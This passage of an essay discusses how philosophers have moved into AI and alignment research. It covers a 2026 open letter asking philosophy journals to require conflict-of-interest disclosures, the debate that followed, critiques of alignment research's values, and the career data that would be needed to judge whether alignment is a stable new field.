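Nobody has petitioned against machine-learning researchers holding philosophy chairs, because none seem to hold one. The closest counterpart to the 1913 petition is a July 2026 open letter about financial conflicts of interest. In *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* (2026), the philosophers of science O'Connor and Callender asked philosophy journals to make authors disclose such conflicts. The letter had about 170 signatures when Daily Nous published their case for it.

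The letter covers paid work, grants and investments, as well as unpaid consulting, privileged access to data or models, and close friendships with company employees, according to Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest in publications* (2026). Using the tobacco industry as their model, O'Connor and Callender argue that a company can mislead people without paying anyone to write falsehoods, by funding only the subjects that suit it. A soft-drinks firm, for instance, might pay for sound research on exercise. UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026) reports that O'Connor told *Science* that philosophy's connections with industry had grown greatly in five years.

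Victor Kumar, a philosopher who is enthusiastic about AI but takes no money from the industry, replied in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* (2026). He accepted disclosure in principle but thought the clause on personal relationships went too far. He argued that the literature already leans heavily against AI, because journals favor articles that find problems with it, so a few industry-funded enthusiasts reduce the imbalance. He also feared that disclosure would lead to exclusion. Callender answered that he and O'Connor were asking only for transparency, though he thought cutting ties was right in special cases such as tobacco. He added that a handful of scientists had been enough to spread doubt about climate change.

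Callender is right that a minority can have a large effect when an industry publicises their work. Kumar's point about journals is also plausible, but establishing it would require a count of submitted and published articles, and a disclosure rule would not reveal that kind of bias. The letter has little in common with the complaint of 1913, which was about who held the chairs. Its signatories want to know who pays philosophers and do not object to experiments.

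The older grievance reappears in the comments on Lassiter's analysis, although the jobs are now going to other philosophers. One reader thought there had been more jobs in AI in 2026 than in aesthetics over the previous ten years, and predicted that the people hired would train students in their own specialty. Another advised candidates to "throw a bone" to AI in their publications and return to their real interests once they had a job.

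Philosophers have also objected to the work itself. Dung, in *Values in science and AI alignment research*, argues that empirical alignment research depends heavily on moral and political values and handles them badly, which threatens its reliability and its benefit to society. He wants researchers to state these values openly and accept criticism from outside the field, including the public. The objection is strong where developers choose which answers to reward. It is weaker against an experiment that tests whether a model can locate a change in its own activations, although values still influence which experiments a company pays for.

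Dan Kaufman's attack, in Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026), is closer in tone to the quarrels before the First World War. His main target is philosophers who use AI to do their research, but he also mocks colleagues who worry about obligations to AI. He argues that beauty, value and virtue presuppose human feelings, which software lacks, and that philosophy never settles its disputes. A reader replied that the lack of settled disputes is a selection effect, because questions move into sciences of their own once people make progress on them. This happened to the questions of whether matter consists of atoms and whether the universe had a beginning, which philosophers once debated. By this argument, part of the philosophy of mind could move into machine learning, as part of it once moved into psychology.

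Engineers have published less criticism of philosophers than philosophers have of engineers. They have mainly complained about alignment as a whole, which many regarded as speculative. *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* acknowledges that machine-learning researchers help alignment researchers become more precise and better acquainted with earlier work, although its author would have preferred the contact to come later. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, took a different view in an October 2025 talk, *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. He described the field as small and thinly resourced, and said a few ideas from other disciplines could make a disproportionate difference.

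### The data that would decide

The available figures cover AI researchers and philosophers in general, not people who moved into alignment. Deciding between the three readings requires records of individual careers, including those of people who tried alignment and left.

| Career record | A new hybrid role | Idea hybridization | Philosophers moving to companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who trained recent entrants | Earlier alignment researchers | General machine-learning researchers | Philosophy departments |
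| Prospects before the move | Good or poor | Good, with no change of post | Failed applications for philosophy posts |
| Next job after an alignment post | Another alignment post | Other machine-learning research | Another company post |
| When someone leaves | The employer seeks an alignment researcher | Existing staff absorb the work | The employer seeks another philosopher |

Much of this information already exists in separate places. The Census study of AI pay could be extended to compare the pay and later jobs of scientists who published on alignment with those of similar scientists who did not. Jennings's database records where philosophy graduates went, but finding out which posts they had applied for first would require a survey. To trace who trained whom, a historian could use doctoral supervisors and fellowship mentors to draw the kind of chart that Ben-David and Collins drew for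 German psychologists.

The comparison group matters most for the third row. Suppose that 30 of the 100 people who took alignment posts in 2022 had moved to other machine-learning work by 2026. That would look like a weak role, unless speech-recognition researchers had changed specialty at the same rate, in which case alignment would be as stable as a long-established field.
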